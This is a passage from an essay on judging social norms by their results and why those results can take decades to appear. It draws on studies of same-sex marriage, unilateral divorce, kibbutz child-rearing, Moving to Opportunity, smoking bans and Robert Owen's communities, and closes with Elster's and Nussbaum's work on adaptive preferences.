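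Opponents had predicted, according to Badgett and colleagues, that same-sex marriage would harm religious freedom, the children of same-sex couples and public budgets, and would make different-sex couples less willing to marry. Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, told Congress that it might affect children's development and "thereby future society as a whole" (Good Morning America, *20 years of marriage rights for same-sex couples. Research disputes apocalyptic fears*). Supporters predicted economic and social benefits for the couples. Some gay and lesbian critics opposed the campaign because they thought marriage was a patriarchal institution and feared that people who stayed unmarried would face more stigma.

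In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and UCLA published a review of the evidence on same-sex marriage. Benjamin Karney and Melanie Zaber, who led it, told the Los Angeles Times that their team had found 96 studies that measured some outcome, excluding purely legal, theoretical and qualitative work. The studies covered LGBT people and same-sex couples, the children of same-sex parents, and everyone else. According to Karney, every study found either a benefit or no effect. Smith, who co-wrote the review, summarises its findings in *Same-Sex Marriage in the United States*. Legal marriage was associated with less stress and depression among LGBTQ+ people, a significant fall in suicide attempts among teenagers, and higher earnings and better health insurance for couples who married. Many of the health benefits also reached people who had not married, which is some evidence against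 the fear about stigma. Same-sex and different-sex couples divorced at similar rates.

The team also ran its own analysis of marriage and divorce. Because states changed their laws in different years, it could treat each state as a natural experiment. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

estimated effect = change in states that had legalised − change over the same years in states that had not

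If divorce fell by 4 per cent in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero, whatever caused the fall. The team found that new marriages rose by about 10 per cent overall, and by 1 to 2 per cent among different-sex couples. It found no consistent evidence of more divorce or unmarried cohabitation, and high-school seniors' attitudes towards marriage improved slightly, if they changed at all. Zaber suggested that public talk about the advantages of marriage had reminded different-sex couples of them, but said the team could not test this.

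The comparison is good evidence against the claim that legalising same-sex marriage in a state would discourage other couples there from marrying. It would miss an effect that reached every state at once, such as a national change in what people think marriage is for, because that would appear in both groups of states and cancel out. It also assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. When RAND published its review, the first children born in Massachusetts under the new law were only about twenty. Researchers already had some evidence about families like theirs, because many same-sex couples had brought up children before they could marry. But nobody who grew up with the norm had yet reached middle age, and Romney's prediction about future society is partly about those people.

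The Williams Institute (2025), a research centre at UCLA, estimates that 823,000 same-sex couples in the United States are married. In its survey of 484 married LGBTQ+ people, *Marriage equality improved security, stability, and life satisfaction for same-sex couples*, respondents described greater security and more acceptance from family and society. Anderson would want to hear from them because the law affects them most directly. But people who chose to marry and stayed married are likely to speak well of it, and we learn little from the survey about those who divorced or never wished to marry.

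The timing partly supports Fuerstein. Most Americans had changed their minds before the RAND review appeared, so its findings cannot have persuaded them. He would say they learned by meeting openly gay couples as neighbours, colleagues and fellow parents. But many gay people were living openly before they could marry, and this may have changed both opinion and the law. Support began to rise before most states legalised same-sex marriage, so the rise does not show how much people learned from legalisation.

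Some opponents have not accepted the results. A member of the UCLA team writes in *The results are in, and same-sex marriage was a win for children and society* that new campaigns are repeating the old predictions about children and family stability. The Supreme Court declined to overturn *Obergefell* in November 2025. Some campaigners may not know the research, but others may object to same-sex marriage for reasons that studies of divorce rates can't address.

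### Norms that need no trial

An abolitionist could object to treating the end of slavery as a trial. Even if sugar and cotton production had collapsed for good and freed people had ended up poorer, as predicted, slavery would still have been wrong, because no one may own another person. So nobody needed to see the results of abolition to know that it was right, and waiting for them would have wronged everyone who stayed enslaved in the meantime.

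This objection has wide support. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* treats abolition as a case of moral progress so clear that any method for achieving progress must fit it. If a method implied that ending slavery was no improvement, people would give up the method. They are therefore surer that abolition was an improvement than they are of any theory of how they learned this. Fuerstein also grants part of the objection, agreeing that slavery could be economically worse than free labour without being morally worse for that reason.

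Anderson can reply that this certainty is recent. Clever and well-meaning people reflected on slavery for centuries and accepted it, and their descendants are certain it was wrong partly because of what happened when enslaved people resisted and slavery ended. On her view of morality, resistance is also direct evidence that slavery is wrong, because it shows that enslaved people cannot accept it. And a person with the right principle may still apply it badly, as Condorcet did.

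The objector can accept this history but argue that slaveholders judged badly because they ignored available evidence, and that enslaved people did not need to wait for emancipation to learn that they were being wronged. The objector's point holds for the wrongness of slavery. For centuries, anyone willing to ask enslaved people could have learned the results of slavery. The obstacle was that nobody with power had to ask them, and more time would not have removed it.

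Anderson is right that trials were needed to answer the questions that followed abolition. Nobody could have worked out, from the principle that people are free, whether apprenticeship would amount to freedom, whether a yearly contract would leave a worker able to refuse, or how much land mattered. The freed people's own judgement was an essential part of the answer. Trials could also test the predictions that slaveholders used to excuse delay, such as the claim that former slaves would not work.

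The same division applies to marriage, where Badgett and colleagues separate the debate about fair treatment from the debate about consequences. The RAND review provides evidence about the consequences. If it had found that different-sex marriages fell by 1 per cent, many supporters of equal rights would have answered that the state may not deny marriage to some people to encourage others to marry. The review found a rise instead, but this gives opponents who believe that marriage can only unite a man and a woman no reason to change their minds. Such results cannot settle whether any harm could justify excluding people from marriage, or how large it would have to be.

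Such questions can be sorted by asking whether people would change their view if the results went the other way. Few people would now accept slavery even if abolition had reduced sugar exports, but many would drop the six o'clock rule if it made the staff lonelier at sixty. A slaveholder might also have refused to change his view, so this test shows which beliefs people treat as open to trial, but cannot prove that they are right to do so. People who believed that same-sex couples deserved equal treatment could act on that belief without waiting twenty years, but finding out how children fare over a lifetime under the new law does take time, and part of the answer is not yet known.

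## Why results take decades to appear

The second premise of the argument about time is that many of a norm's results appear only after decades, as some will for children who grow up under same-sex marriage laws. This is partly because people live a long time. A norm's main results can also come late because they depend on how many other people follow it, or because people keep their old habits for years after the norm changes. Several of these causes can delay the results of the same norm.

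### Four causes of lag

Some norms have effects that build up slowly and matter most late in life. In the first half of the twentieth century, it became normal for American men to smoke in offices, restaurants and other people's living rooms, and a good host offered his guests cigarettes. Smoking damages the lungs for decades before cancer appears. Cigarette sales per adult in the United States peaked in the early 1960s, but men's death rate from lung cancer kept rising until about 1990. Someone who judged the custom in 1930 by the smokers he knew would have seen that many enjoyed it and a few had coughs, but not the cancers that appeared decades later.

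Other results fall on children. A six-year-old has no earnings, no marriage and no children of her own, so observers cannot measure how her upbringing affects these things, however closely they watch her. They can measure her school marks, but marks help only if they predict the adult result. The wait for a result of this kind is easy to calculate:

years to wait = age at which the result appears − age at which the child began to live by the norm

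If a norm applies from birth and researchers want to measure its effect on earnings at age thirty, they have to wait thirty years, then spend a few more collecting and analysing the data.

Some results appear only once most people follow a norm and expect others to. An employee who is the only one to stop answering messages learns little about an office where everyone stops, and in a whole country this difficulty can last for years. In 1993 Norway reserved four weeks of its paid parental leave for fathers. Only about 3 per cent of fathers had taken leave before then, and a man who did might reasonably fear that his employer would think him uncommitted. *Peer Effects in Program Participation* (Dahl, Løken and Mogstad, 2014) found that when the reform led one man to take leave, his colleagues became 11 percentage points more likely to take it, and his brothers 15 points. The effect on colleagues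 was more than twice as large when the first man was a senior manager, which suggests that men were watching how the employer reacted. By the mid-2000s about 70 per cent of fathers took leave. The career of one of the few fathers who took leave in 1990 is therefore poor evidence of how leave affected an ordinary father in 2006.

Finally, people bring to a new norm the plans, skills and marriages they formed under the old one. Suppose a country makes divorce easier. Some couples who married before the change have wanted to part for years, and now they do. Couples who marry afterwards know that either of them can leave, so they may choose more carefully. The change in the divorce rate in any year mixes these two groups:

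observed effect = s × (effect on couples who married before the change) + (1 − s) × (effect on couples who married after it)

Let s be the share of married couples who married before the law changed. Suppose the new law adds 4 divorces a year per 1,000 of these couples and prevents 4 per 1,000 among couples who married later. The observed effect is then +2 when s is three-quarters, zero when it is half, and −2 when it is a quarter. Its sign changes although neither group has changed its behaviour. The early figures accurately describe the first years but are a poor guide to life under the norm once it has settled.

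### Unilateral divorce in the United States

Until about 1970, most Americans who wanted a divorce had to prove that their spouse was at fault, for example through adultery, or persuade the spouse to agree. Couples who did agree often made false claims of adultery. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, the governor of California, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, which economists call unilateral divorce. Many states followed over the next two decades. The norm had been that marriage binds both people until both want to leave, and these laws replaced it with one that lets either person leave.

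Divorce was rising quickly at the time, from 10.6 divorces per 1,000 married women in 1965 to 20.3 in 1975, according to *The Long-Term Effects of the Divorce Revolution*. To estimate how much of this rise the laws had caused, economists compared states that had changed their laws with states that had not, as the RAND team later did for same-sex marriage. Friedberg (1998), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?*, estimated that the divorce rate would have been about 6 per cent lower without unilateral divorce, and that the laws explained 17 per cent of its rise between 1968 and 1988.

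Wolfers (2006), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, reopened the question by letting the effect vary with the number of years since the reform. He found that divorce jumped after a state changed its law but that most of the rise had reversed within a decade, and he concluded that the laws explained very little of the long rise in divorce. Friedberg had reached a different result because she gave each state its own straight-line trend, in case divorce there was already rising faster than elsewhere. If divorce jumps when the law changes and then falls back, a line fitted through the whole period will slope downwards. The analysis then treats the fall as something that would have happened anyway, so the law appears to have caused a lasting rise.

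*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) gives similar year-by-year estimates for suicide. The table compares some of these with Wolfers's estimates for divorce, which *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) reproduces. The two studies count years slightly differently, so the rows match only to within a year.

| Years after the reform | Effect on yearly divorces per 1,000 people | Effect on women's suicide rate |
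|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +0.27 | −1.5% |
| 5–6 | +0.16 | −3.0% |
| 9–10 | −0.12 | −10.0% |
| 13–14 | −0.46 | −12.8% |
| Last period measured | −0.51 (year 15 onwards) | −18.7% (year 19 onwards) |

Wolfers's yearly figures add up to about 1.6 extra divorces per 1,000 people over the first eight years and about 1.8 fewer over the next six. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the later fall had cancelled the early rise by the fourteenth year. A state legislature that reviewed its law after six years would have seen extra divorces in every year so far. The mixture of couples described above may explain the reversal, since unhappy marriages made under the old law ended first and people who married under the new law chose more carefully.

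*The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates* (Lee and Solon, 2011) varied the method of estimation and the way of expressing the divorce rate, found Wolfers's results "extremely fragile", and concluded that the effect of the laws remained unclear. Later work has given his results more support. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) applied newer methods for reforms whose effects differ from state to state, and these gave similar estimates of a rise of about 0.2 divorces per 1,000 people a year over the first eight years. Using one such method, *Testing Sign Agreement* found that the switch from more divorce to less was too large to put down to chance. The early rise and its end therefore look fairly secure. The fall below the starting level is less certain, because it becomes clear only about eleven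 years after the reform, when the states may have diverged in many other ways.

The results for wives came more slowly. Stevenson and Wolfers used death certificates from 1964 to 1996 and counted 37 reforms. In the first six years after a reform, women's suicide rate barely differed from the rate they would have expected without it. After seven or eight years it was 8 per cent lower than expected, and it went on falling, mostly among women aged 25 to 65. Men's suicide rate showed no clear change. Stevenson and Wolfers suggest that the right to leave helped wives in violent marriages, both those who used it and those whose husbands now knew they could.

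Surveys from 1976 and 1985 fit this explanation. In the states that had changed their laws, the share of couples in which the husband had hit or otherwise attacked his wife in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points. In the other states it rose by 2.5 points. The difference between these changes was about a third of the usual rate. The surveys covered only couples who were still together, so we cannot tell from them how much of the fall came from violent couples separating. Stevenson and Wolfers also found about 10 per cent fewer murders of women by their partners, but they warn that this decline may have begun before the laws changed.

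The direction of the suicide result is better established than its size. *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) re-estimated it with a newer method and found an average fall of 3.76 per cent, compared with Stevenson and Wolfers's 8 to 10 per cent over twenty years. Nobody has shown why the effect took so long to appear. A wife's right to leave may make little difference at home until she and her husband both know women who have left and managed, in which case the effect would depend partly on other people.

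The effects of unilateral divorce on children were the last to appear. Gruber (2004), in *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?*, used 40 years of census data to study adults who had lived under unilateral divorce as children. They had less schooling and lower family incomes than other adults, and they tended to marry and separate earlier. Researchers could not have found this much sooner, because a child born in California in 1969, the year Reagan signed the law, turned 25 only in 1994. In the 2000 working paper that preceded the article, Gruber wrote that the ultimate implications still depended on the long-run effects of early marriage on these people.

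*The Long Run Consequences of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Children*, which covers 11 Western European countries, also reports that growing up under such laws had adverse effects. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from divorce itself and how much from changes inside marriages that last. To study divorce itself, Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025), in *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*, used tax and census records for more than five million American children. They compared siblings who were different ages when their parents divorced and so spent different amounts of childhood in a divided family. Divorce lowered the children's adult earnings and raised their chances of imprisonment and early death. A summary of the study, the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Parental Divorce and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, reports the largest loss, about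 6 percentiles, for children who were one year old at the time, and almost none for those who were 25. The study shows how a divorce affects the couple's children, but not how an easier divorce law affects children in general, most of whose parents stay together.

After five years, unilateral divorce appeared to have increased divorce and brought little benefit. After twenty, the law was no longer causing extra divorces, and fewer women were killing themselves. After thirty, people who had grown up under the law seemed to be worse off in several ways. None of these findings replaces the others, because the effects fell on different people. A legislature that waited for all of them would still have to decide how to weigh a mother's safety against her son's schooling.

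### Communal child-rearing in the kibbutz

The divorce laws changed the conditions of family life, whereas the founders of the kibbutz set out to redesign it. A kibbutz is an Israeli collective settlement whose members traditionally owned everything in common, and the first, Degania, dates from 1910. From the 1920s, most kibbutzim also raised their children communally. In their first months, babies moved into a children's house, where a caregiver called a metapelet looked after a small group of them. Parents usually spent a few hours with their children in the late afternoon, and at night the children slept there while a watchwoman made rounds. The founders wanted women to work as men's equals and children to feel that they belonged to the whole community. The adults had volunteered and could leave, as Mill required of people who try out new arrangements, but the children had no choice about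 taking part.

For decades the results looked mixed. In the 1950s the American psychologist Albert Rabin found that kibbutz babies were slightly behind babies from ordinary farming families on tests of development, but that kibbutz ten-year-olds did at least as well as their counterparts, so critics and supporters could both cite his findings. Neither side could say much about how securely the children were attached to their parents, because psychologists had no standard way to measure attachment until the late 1960s, when Mary Ainsworth devised the Strange Situation. In this test, a mother leaves her one-year-old in an unfamiliar room for a few minutes, and observers record how the child greets her when she returns. A child who seeks comfort from her and soon settles counts as securely attached.

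In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) used this test to compare 23 babies who slept in a children's house with 25 who spent their days in one but went home to sleep. They found that 80 per cent of the babies who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of the others. The groups had similar temperaments, daytime care and play with their mothers. The researchers concluded that the harm came from the nights, when a baby who woke and cried could not reach her mother. With only 48 babies, the size of the gap is uncertain.

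Scharf (2001) found a similar pattern in adolescents. Those who had slept in children's houses throughout childhood coped less well with imagined separations from their parents and more often showed signs of insecurity when they talked about them. Those who had moved home before the age of about six did not differ from adolescents who had always slept at home, so the effect depended on how long the arrangement lasted.

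By the time of these studies the norm had nearly disappeared. Some parents had been asking for their children to sleep at home since the 1950s and 1960s, and kibbutzim changed over one at a time. The cost of adding bedrooms to family homes slowed the change. By the mid-1990s only a few kibbutzim still kept communal sleeping, and by the end of the decade none did. Many of the mothers who pressed for the change had slept in children's houses themselves.

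About seventy years passed between the start of the norm and the study that identified its main fault. Part of the delay came from the time children take to grow up, since the first generation became parents in the 1940s and 1950s, just before the first demands for change. The rest came from the lack of a test, since psychologists could have run the 1994 comparison on one-year-olds in 1930 if they had known what to look for. Kibbutz parents demanded change before that study, and their own memories of childhood were also evidence, although the people who had disliked the arrangement most may have left the kibbutz before they could change it.

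### The Moving to Opportunity experiment

Neither the divorce laws nor the children's houses had a randomly chosen comparison group, so other differences between the people involved may account for some of the results. Moving to Opportunity had such a group. Between 1994 and 1998 the United States housing department enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in poor districts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery gave some of them a rent voucher that they could use only in a neighbourhood where fewer than 10 per cent of residents were poor. Others received an ordinary voucher, and a control group received no new voucher. The experiment did not test a norm, but it shows how waiting can change a verdict even when researchers have done everything else well.

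The early results were disappointing and seemed to show that better neighbourhoods did not lift families out of poverty. In *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) studied the families four to seven years after the lottery. The adults' mental health had improved, but they were no more likely to have work and earned no more. Teenage girls were doing somewhat better than girls in the control group, and teenage boys somewhat worse. Children's test scores had not risen. A further evaluation, ten to fifteen years after the lottery, again found better health among the adults and no gain in earnings.

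Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the children to tax records up to 2012. They divided them by age at the time of the lottery. Among those who had been under thirteen, people whose families won the restricted voucher earned on average $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than people in the control group. But a little under half of the winning families had used the voucher, so this average includes many children who never moved. Assuming that an unused voucher made no difference to anyone, the effect of moving is:

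effect on children who moved = difference between the groups ÷ share of families who used the voucher

The younger children earned about $3,500, or 31 per cent, more than children in the control group, and were more likely to go to college. For children who had been thirteen or older, the estimated effects were slightly negative, but small enough to be due to chance.

The early studies were accurate about what they measured, but the children who would gain most were still at school. The only children old enough to have jobs at the first follow-up had moved as teenagers, and that group gained least. Test scores might have been an early sign of the later gains, but they stayed flat and were misleading. Even the 2016 study could not cover everyone, because a child who was four in 1996 was only twenty when its data ended.

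### A timetable for one norm

Suppose that in one country, most children of separated parents have lived with their mothers and visited their fathers, but people come to expect these children to spend half the week with each parent. In the year the norm changes, a couple separates at 35 with a five-year-old child.

| Years after adoption | Ages of the parents and child | What observers can learn by then | What they still cannot know |
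|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 and 6 | Whether parents keep to the rule, how the child sleeps, how often the parents quarrel at handovers | Whether the first year's upset is a passing reaction |
| 5 | 40 and 10 | School marks, the child's mental health, whether the father is still involved, the mother's earnings, any new partners | Whether the child will form lasting relationships |
| 25 | 60 and 30 | The child's education and pay, whether she has married or separated, how close she is to each parent | Whether she will look after her father when he is frail |
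| 60 | 95 and 65 | Who cared for the parents in old age, what they left to whom, how the grandchildren turned out | How the child will fare in her own old age |

Some of the results in the five-year row are already available for a related norm, joint custody. *Life After Divorce* (Canessa, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) found that joint custody raised children's test scores and left their mental health unchanged. Fathers became more likely to remarry, and separated parents lived closer to each other. There was no measurable effect on mothers' work or mental health, and no change in allegations of violence between the parents. These results favour joint custody, but we can learn little from them about how close a child will be to her father at thirty.

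The table shows the shortest possible wait. It starts with a couple who had their child under the old norm, when the mother may have given up work because she expected to have the child if they ever separated. A couple who have children under the new norm may divide paid work and childcare differently from the start, and this could matter more than anything that happens after a separation. If such couples become typical only ten years after adoption, then each row for them moves back by ten years:

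lag = years until the norm is ordinary + (age at which the result appears − age at which people begin to live by it)

If families take ten years to change their habits, a result that appears at thirty in a child who starts at five would take 35 years to show. Both the ten years and the 25 that follow are rough estimates. Habits change at different speeds in different families, and the norm itself may change before the results appear. After sixty years, the country might have adopted another arrangement, and observers would be learning about a way of life that few people still followed.

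The last row matters even to a parent who has to choose an arrangement this year and cannot wait until 2086. On most views the child's first ten years count for a good deal by themselves, so people can reasonably adopt the norm on the evidence of the first two rows. But they are then betting that the later results will not outweigh the earlier ones. Moving to Opportunity shows that flat early results can hide a large gain, and the divorce laws show that early results can also hide a loss.

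### Norms whose results come quickly

The results of many norms appear much sooner. In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs, and Scotland followed in March 2006. Menzies and colleagues (2006) examined 77 non-smoking bar workers in eastern Scotland shortly before the Scottish ban and twice after it. Before the ban, 79 per cent had symptoms such as coughing, wheezing or sore eyes. This fell to 53 per cent one month after the ban and 47 per cent after two months. Their lungs also worked better, and their blood contained less cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Some workers may have reported fewer symptoms because they expected to feel better, but that would not explain the drop in cotinine.

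Heart attacks fell almost as quickly. Pell and colleagues (2008) counted admissions to nine Scottish hospitals for heart attacks and related conditions, and found 17 per cent fewer in the ten months after the ban than in the same months a year before. Admissions fell by 4 per cent in England, which had no ban yet. A larger study of England's own ban, introduced in 2007, attributed a fall of only about 2.4 per cent to it, so the Scottish figure probably overstates the effect. Still, within three years of the first ban, legislators had evidence of its effect on the people it was meant to protect.

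Traffic rules can show results even sooner. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre, having announced that residents would then vote on whether to keep the charge. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth almost at once. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but in September a narrow majority of those who voted in the city supported it, and it became permanent the following year.

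These norms avoided all four causes of lag. Smoke irritates the eyes and lungs within hours, so results appeared quickly rather than in old age, and they affected bar workers and drivers rather than children who had yet to grow up. The law changed everybody's behaviour on one day, so people could see immediately what the norm was like when others followed it. People could also drop the old habits at once, because they involved choices made often, such as a driver's route each morning, unlike the choice of a spouse, which a person may make only once. It also helped that the authorities knew what to measure and had counted it before the change, whereas the kibbutz had no such measure of attachment for half a century.

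Quick results can depend on earlier studies that took decades, though. Smoking bans also affect lung cancer, and a barman who started work in 2004 may not find out for thirty years whether the ban protected him. Nobody thought it necessary to wait, because doctors had been following smokers since the 1950s and already knew what years of smoke do to people. They could measure the cotinine in a barman's blood in 2006 and say something about his chances of lung cancer in 2036. Doing the same for the custody norm requires knowing how a ten-year-old's school marks and moods relate to the way she will treat her father when she is fifty, and researchers know far less about that.

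## Why results are hard to read

After a norm's late results arrive, people still have to work out whether the norm caused them and whether they are good. More time does not always help. Robert Owen, who ran New Lanark, waited more than twenty years before he declared his principles proved. In *A New View of Society*, whose first essays appeared in 1813, he also claimed that the principles applied to "all times, persons, and circumstances". But the community he founded at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825 broke up in less than two years.

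Owen spent only part of the twenty years at New Lanark. He took over the mills there in about 1800, after managing others near Manchester. In *An Address to the Inhabitants of New Lanark* (1816), he said he had chosen the village because its local circumstances suited his purpose, though his earlier essays had called the circumstances there most unfavourable. The two remarks may be compatible, since the essays were mainly about the workers' bad habits. But if he chose New Lanark because it suited his purpose, his results there are weak support for a claim about all places.

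### Many changes at once

David Dale had founded the mills in 1784. Few local people would work in them, so he took in about 500 children from workhouses and charities and rented houses cheaply to any family that would come. Owen said he took over a village of thieves and drunkards who were deep in debt. But *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, describes Dale's management as admirable. It says Owen changed little at first and gained more freedom over the schools only after fourteen years. If that is right, New Lanark improved less than Owen thought, or much of the improvement came before his best-known reforms.

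The population changed too. Owen stopped taking workhouse children and encouraged settlers with large families. Suppose 20 per cent of the old residents stole from the mill and 5 per cent of the new settlers did. If the settlers came to make up 60 per cent of the village, the share of residents who stole would fall from 20 to 11 per cent, although nobody had become more honest. Owen described many individual reforms, including heavy drinkers who became sober, so the change in population cannot explain all of the improvement. But without figures for the people who stayed throughout, nobody can tell how much it explains.

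Owen also changed a great many rules. By his own account he:

- introduced checks that made theft harder,
- moved the public houses away from the workers' homes,
- fined couples for sex outside marriage,
- ended the privileges of one religious sect,
- stopped employing workhouse apprentices,
- kept children under ten out of the mill,
- gave those children free schooling,
- and improved the houses and sold good food cheaply.

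A village can make or not make each of eight changes, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible villages. Owen could observe only two, New Lanark before the changes and New Lanark after. If the changes did not affect one another, nine well-chosen villages, one for each change and one for the starting point, would be enough to separate their effects. But the changes probably did affect one another, since keeping a child out of the mill does her more good if she has a school to attend.

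Owen could reply that he never meant to test the rules separately. He believed that good circumstances form good characters, and the eight rules together were the good circumstances. This is a fair reply, because people can test a package as a whole. The growing cotton trade might also explain the mill's profits, but according to a history of Owen's communities published by the Bureau of Public Secrets, New Lanark often made money when other mills were losing it. However, someone who knows only that the package worked has to copy all of it, and Owen did not do so at New Harmony, Indiana. He promised residents there equality and eventually common property, whereas the villagers at New Lanark had earned wages from a manager who could dismiss them.

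### Volunteers and numbers

The people also differed, since most adults at New Lanark had come for work, while many at New Harmony had come for Owen's ideas. Volunteers usually make an experiment look better than it would be for everyone, because they want it to succeed and can leave if it does not suit them. But people who volunteer for an ideal may also be hard to satisfy. Paul Brown, a teacher who had hoped for years to live in a society without private property, travelled 300 miles from Tennessee to join New Harmony. In *Twelve Months in New Harmony* (1827), he wrote that Owen had betrayed the cause as soon as he asked members for a single cent for the land.

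According to Brown, the community adopted a constitution promising equality in February 1826 and had set it aside by the time he arrived on 2 April. Owen still owned the estate and wanted members to buy it for 140,000 dollars, with interest, over twelve years. He had planned a preparatory stage of about three years but cut it to less than one because he thought the members were ready. In May the members voted to split into separate societies that would trade with one another in notes representing hours of work. Brown wrote that "there seemed to be a change of measures every week" and that nobody kept to any one of them long enough to show whether it was good or bad.

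Brown was a bitter witness who complained that he had received no credit for most of his work in the gardens and that Owen drank rich coffee at the tavern while the workers drank rye coffee. Still, his account of the changes is detailed, and he took the constitutions from the community's newspaper. If his account is right, New Harmony never tried common property, so its collapse is weak evidence against common property. The collapse does count against Owen's claim that his principles would work for all persons and in all circumstances, unless he could say which principles he had failed to apply.

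The size of Owen's community may have mattered too. Travellers told Brown in the summer of 1825 that about 900 people had already gathered there. *Optimising human community sizes* (2018), a study of three historical sets of small farming communities, found that those of about 50, 150 and 500 people were unusually common and lasted longer than others. Religious belief seemed to help the larger ones stay together, and Owen's community had no shared religion.

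A norm can also succeed in one place because other places have not adopted it. Imagine ten mills that each employ 100 people, drawn from 1,000 workers of whom 200 are unusually steady. If only one mill offers good houses and schools, it can fill all its places with steady workers. If all ten offer them, each can expect 20. The first mill then loses what it gained by attracting better workers and keeps only what it gained by improving them. Owen told other manufacturers that money spent on their workers could return 50 or even 100 per cent, but no one could tell from his figures how much of that return came from each gain.

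The opposite happens when a rule works badly for anyone who follows it alone. Owen thought children should not start in the mills until they were twelve, but he took them at ten because he did not think their parents could afford to wait. If he had insisted on twelve, parents who needed the wages could have sent their children to another mill, and the rule would have seemed to drive families away. From 1815 he campaigned for a law to restrict child labour in every mill.

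### Survival as a measure

Given these difficulties, researchers may judge a community only by how long it lasted, which is at least easy to check. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter did this in her 1972 study of nineteenth-century American utopias, counting a group as successful if it survived for at least 25 years.

By this standard religious communes did much better than secular ones. An earlier count of 143 American communes founded between 1776 and 1900, which Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, cite, found that 63 per cent of the religious communes lasted ten years but only 17 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of breaking up was the same every year, then:

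yearly risk = 1 − (share that lasted ten years)^(1/10)

This gives about 4.5 per cent a year for religious communes and 16 per cent for secular ones. New Harmony's early end was therefore not unusual for a secular commune.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tried to explain the difference. They collected records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. They proposed that someone who accepts demanding rules, such as giving up certain foods, shows that she is committed, so other members can trust her to do her share of the work. The records partly supported this idea. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular communes showed no such pattern.

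The advantage of religion may not hold everywhere. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after they controlled for other factors. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. But if religion helps communes reach old age, controlling for age removes part of its effect from the estimate. Their data also came from a directory that hundreds of communes had declined to join, and it left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a long-lived Christian group.

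Even a perfect record of survival would be a poor measure of whether a life is good. Bader and colleagues describe how the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge explain why religious communes last. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if it disappoints them, while members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death. On this explanation, religious communes last partly because no living member can observe that the reward has failed to come.

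A community can also survive because its members are unable to leave, like the employees who could not afford to resign. Harmful practices can last too. The kibbutzim kept their children's houses far longer than Kanter required, although the nights there harmed some of the children, and slavery lasted for centuries.

Communities that end early may still have done their members good. *The Value of Community*, which draws on interviews with people who had lived in communes in the 1960s and 1970s, questions whether short-lived groups should count as failures. *Owen and Maclure's Lasting Legacy* makes a similar case for New Harmony, because Owen's partner William Maclure drew scientists and teachers there whose influence reached well beyond the town. That influence was a real benefit, but it was not the new form of society Owen had promised. If supporters can choose which results count after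 seeing them, they can call almost any experiment a success.

### Judges whom the norm has formed

Even people who agree on what happened at New Lanark have to decide whether the villagers lived well, and the villagers' own approval may be weak evidence that they did. Owen's main principle was that anyone with enough influence can give a community any character, "from the best to the worst", and Schliesser notes that the villagers learned Owen's principles from an early age. If Owen was right, they would probably have approved of their way of life whether it was good or bad.

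The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, a liking or dislike formed by adjusting to what he could get. Unlike someone who decides to make the best of things, he doesn't notice that he has adjusted. Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers were content before it because they knew of nothing better, and afterwards became richer but wanted far more than they could have. Judged by their satisfaction, industry made them worse off. Elster thought we should first ask how they had come to be satisfied.

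In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were badly malnourished and had no clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they protested to local officials and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor. William James, who judged social experiments by how much outcry they caused, would have had to count those protests against the programme. Nussbaum instead judges by what people are able to do and be, such as live in good health, and she lists the capabilities that everyone should have as a minimum. The list is harder to bias than a survey of satisfaction, but whoever writes it also grew up under norms, so she leaves it open to revision.

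In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. If they disagree, the majority of them decides. Later philosophers call these people competent judges. The same test can be applied to ways of life, and it deals well with the simplest adaptive preferences. It excludes the opinion of the fox, who never tasted the grapes, and that of a villager who has known only New Lanark, however happy she is there.

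Appealing to people who have tried both ways of life works less well when they have adjusted to the one they have now. Elster's work suggests a way to check for this. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she returns to the village and soon prefers it again, her preferences are only adapting to where she lives. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about the two places. This check only works for people who have gone back.

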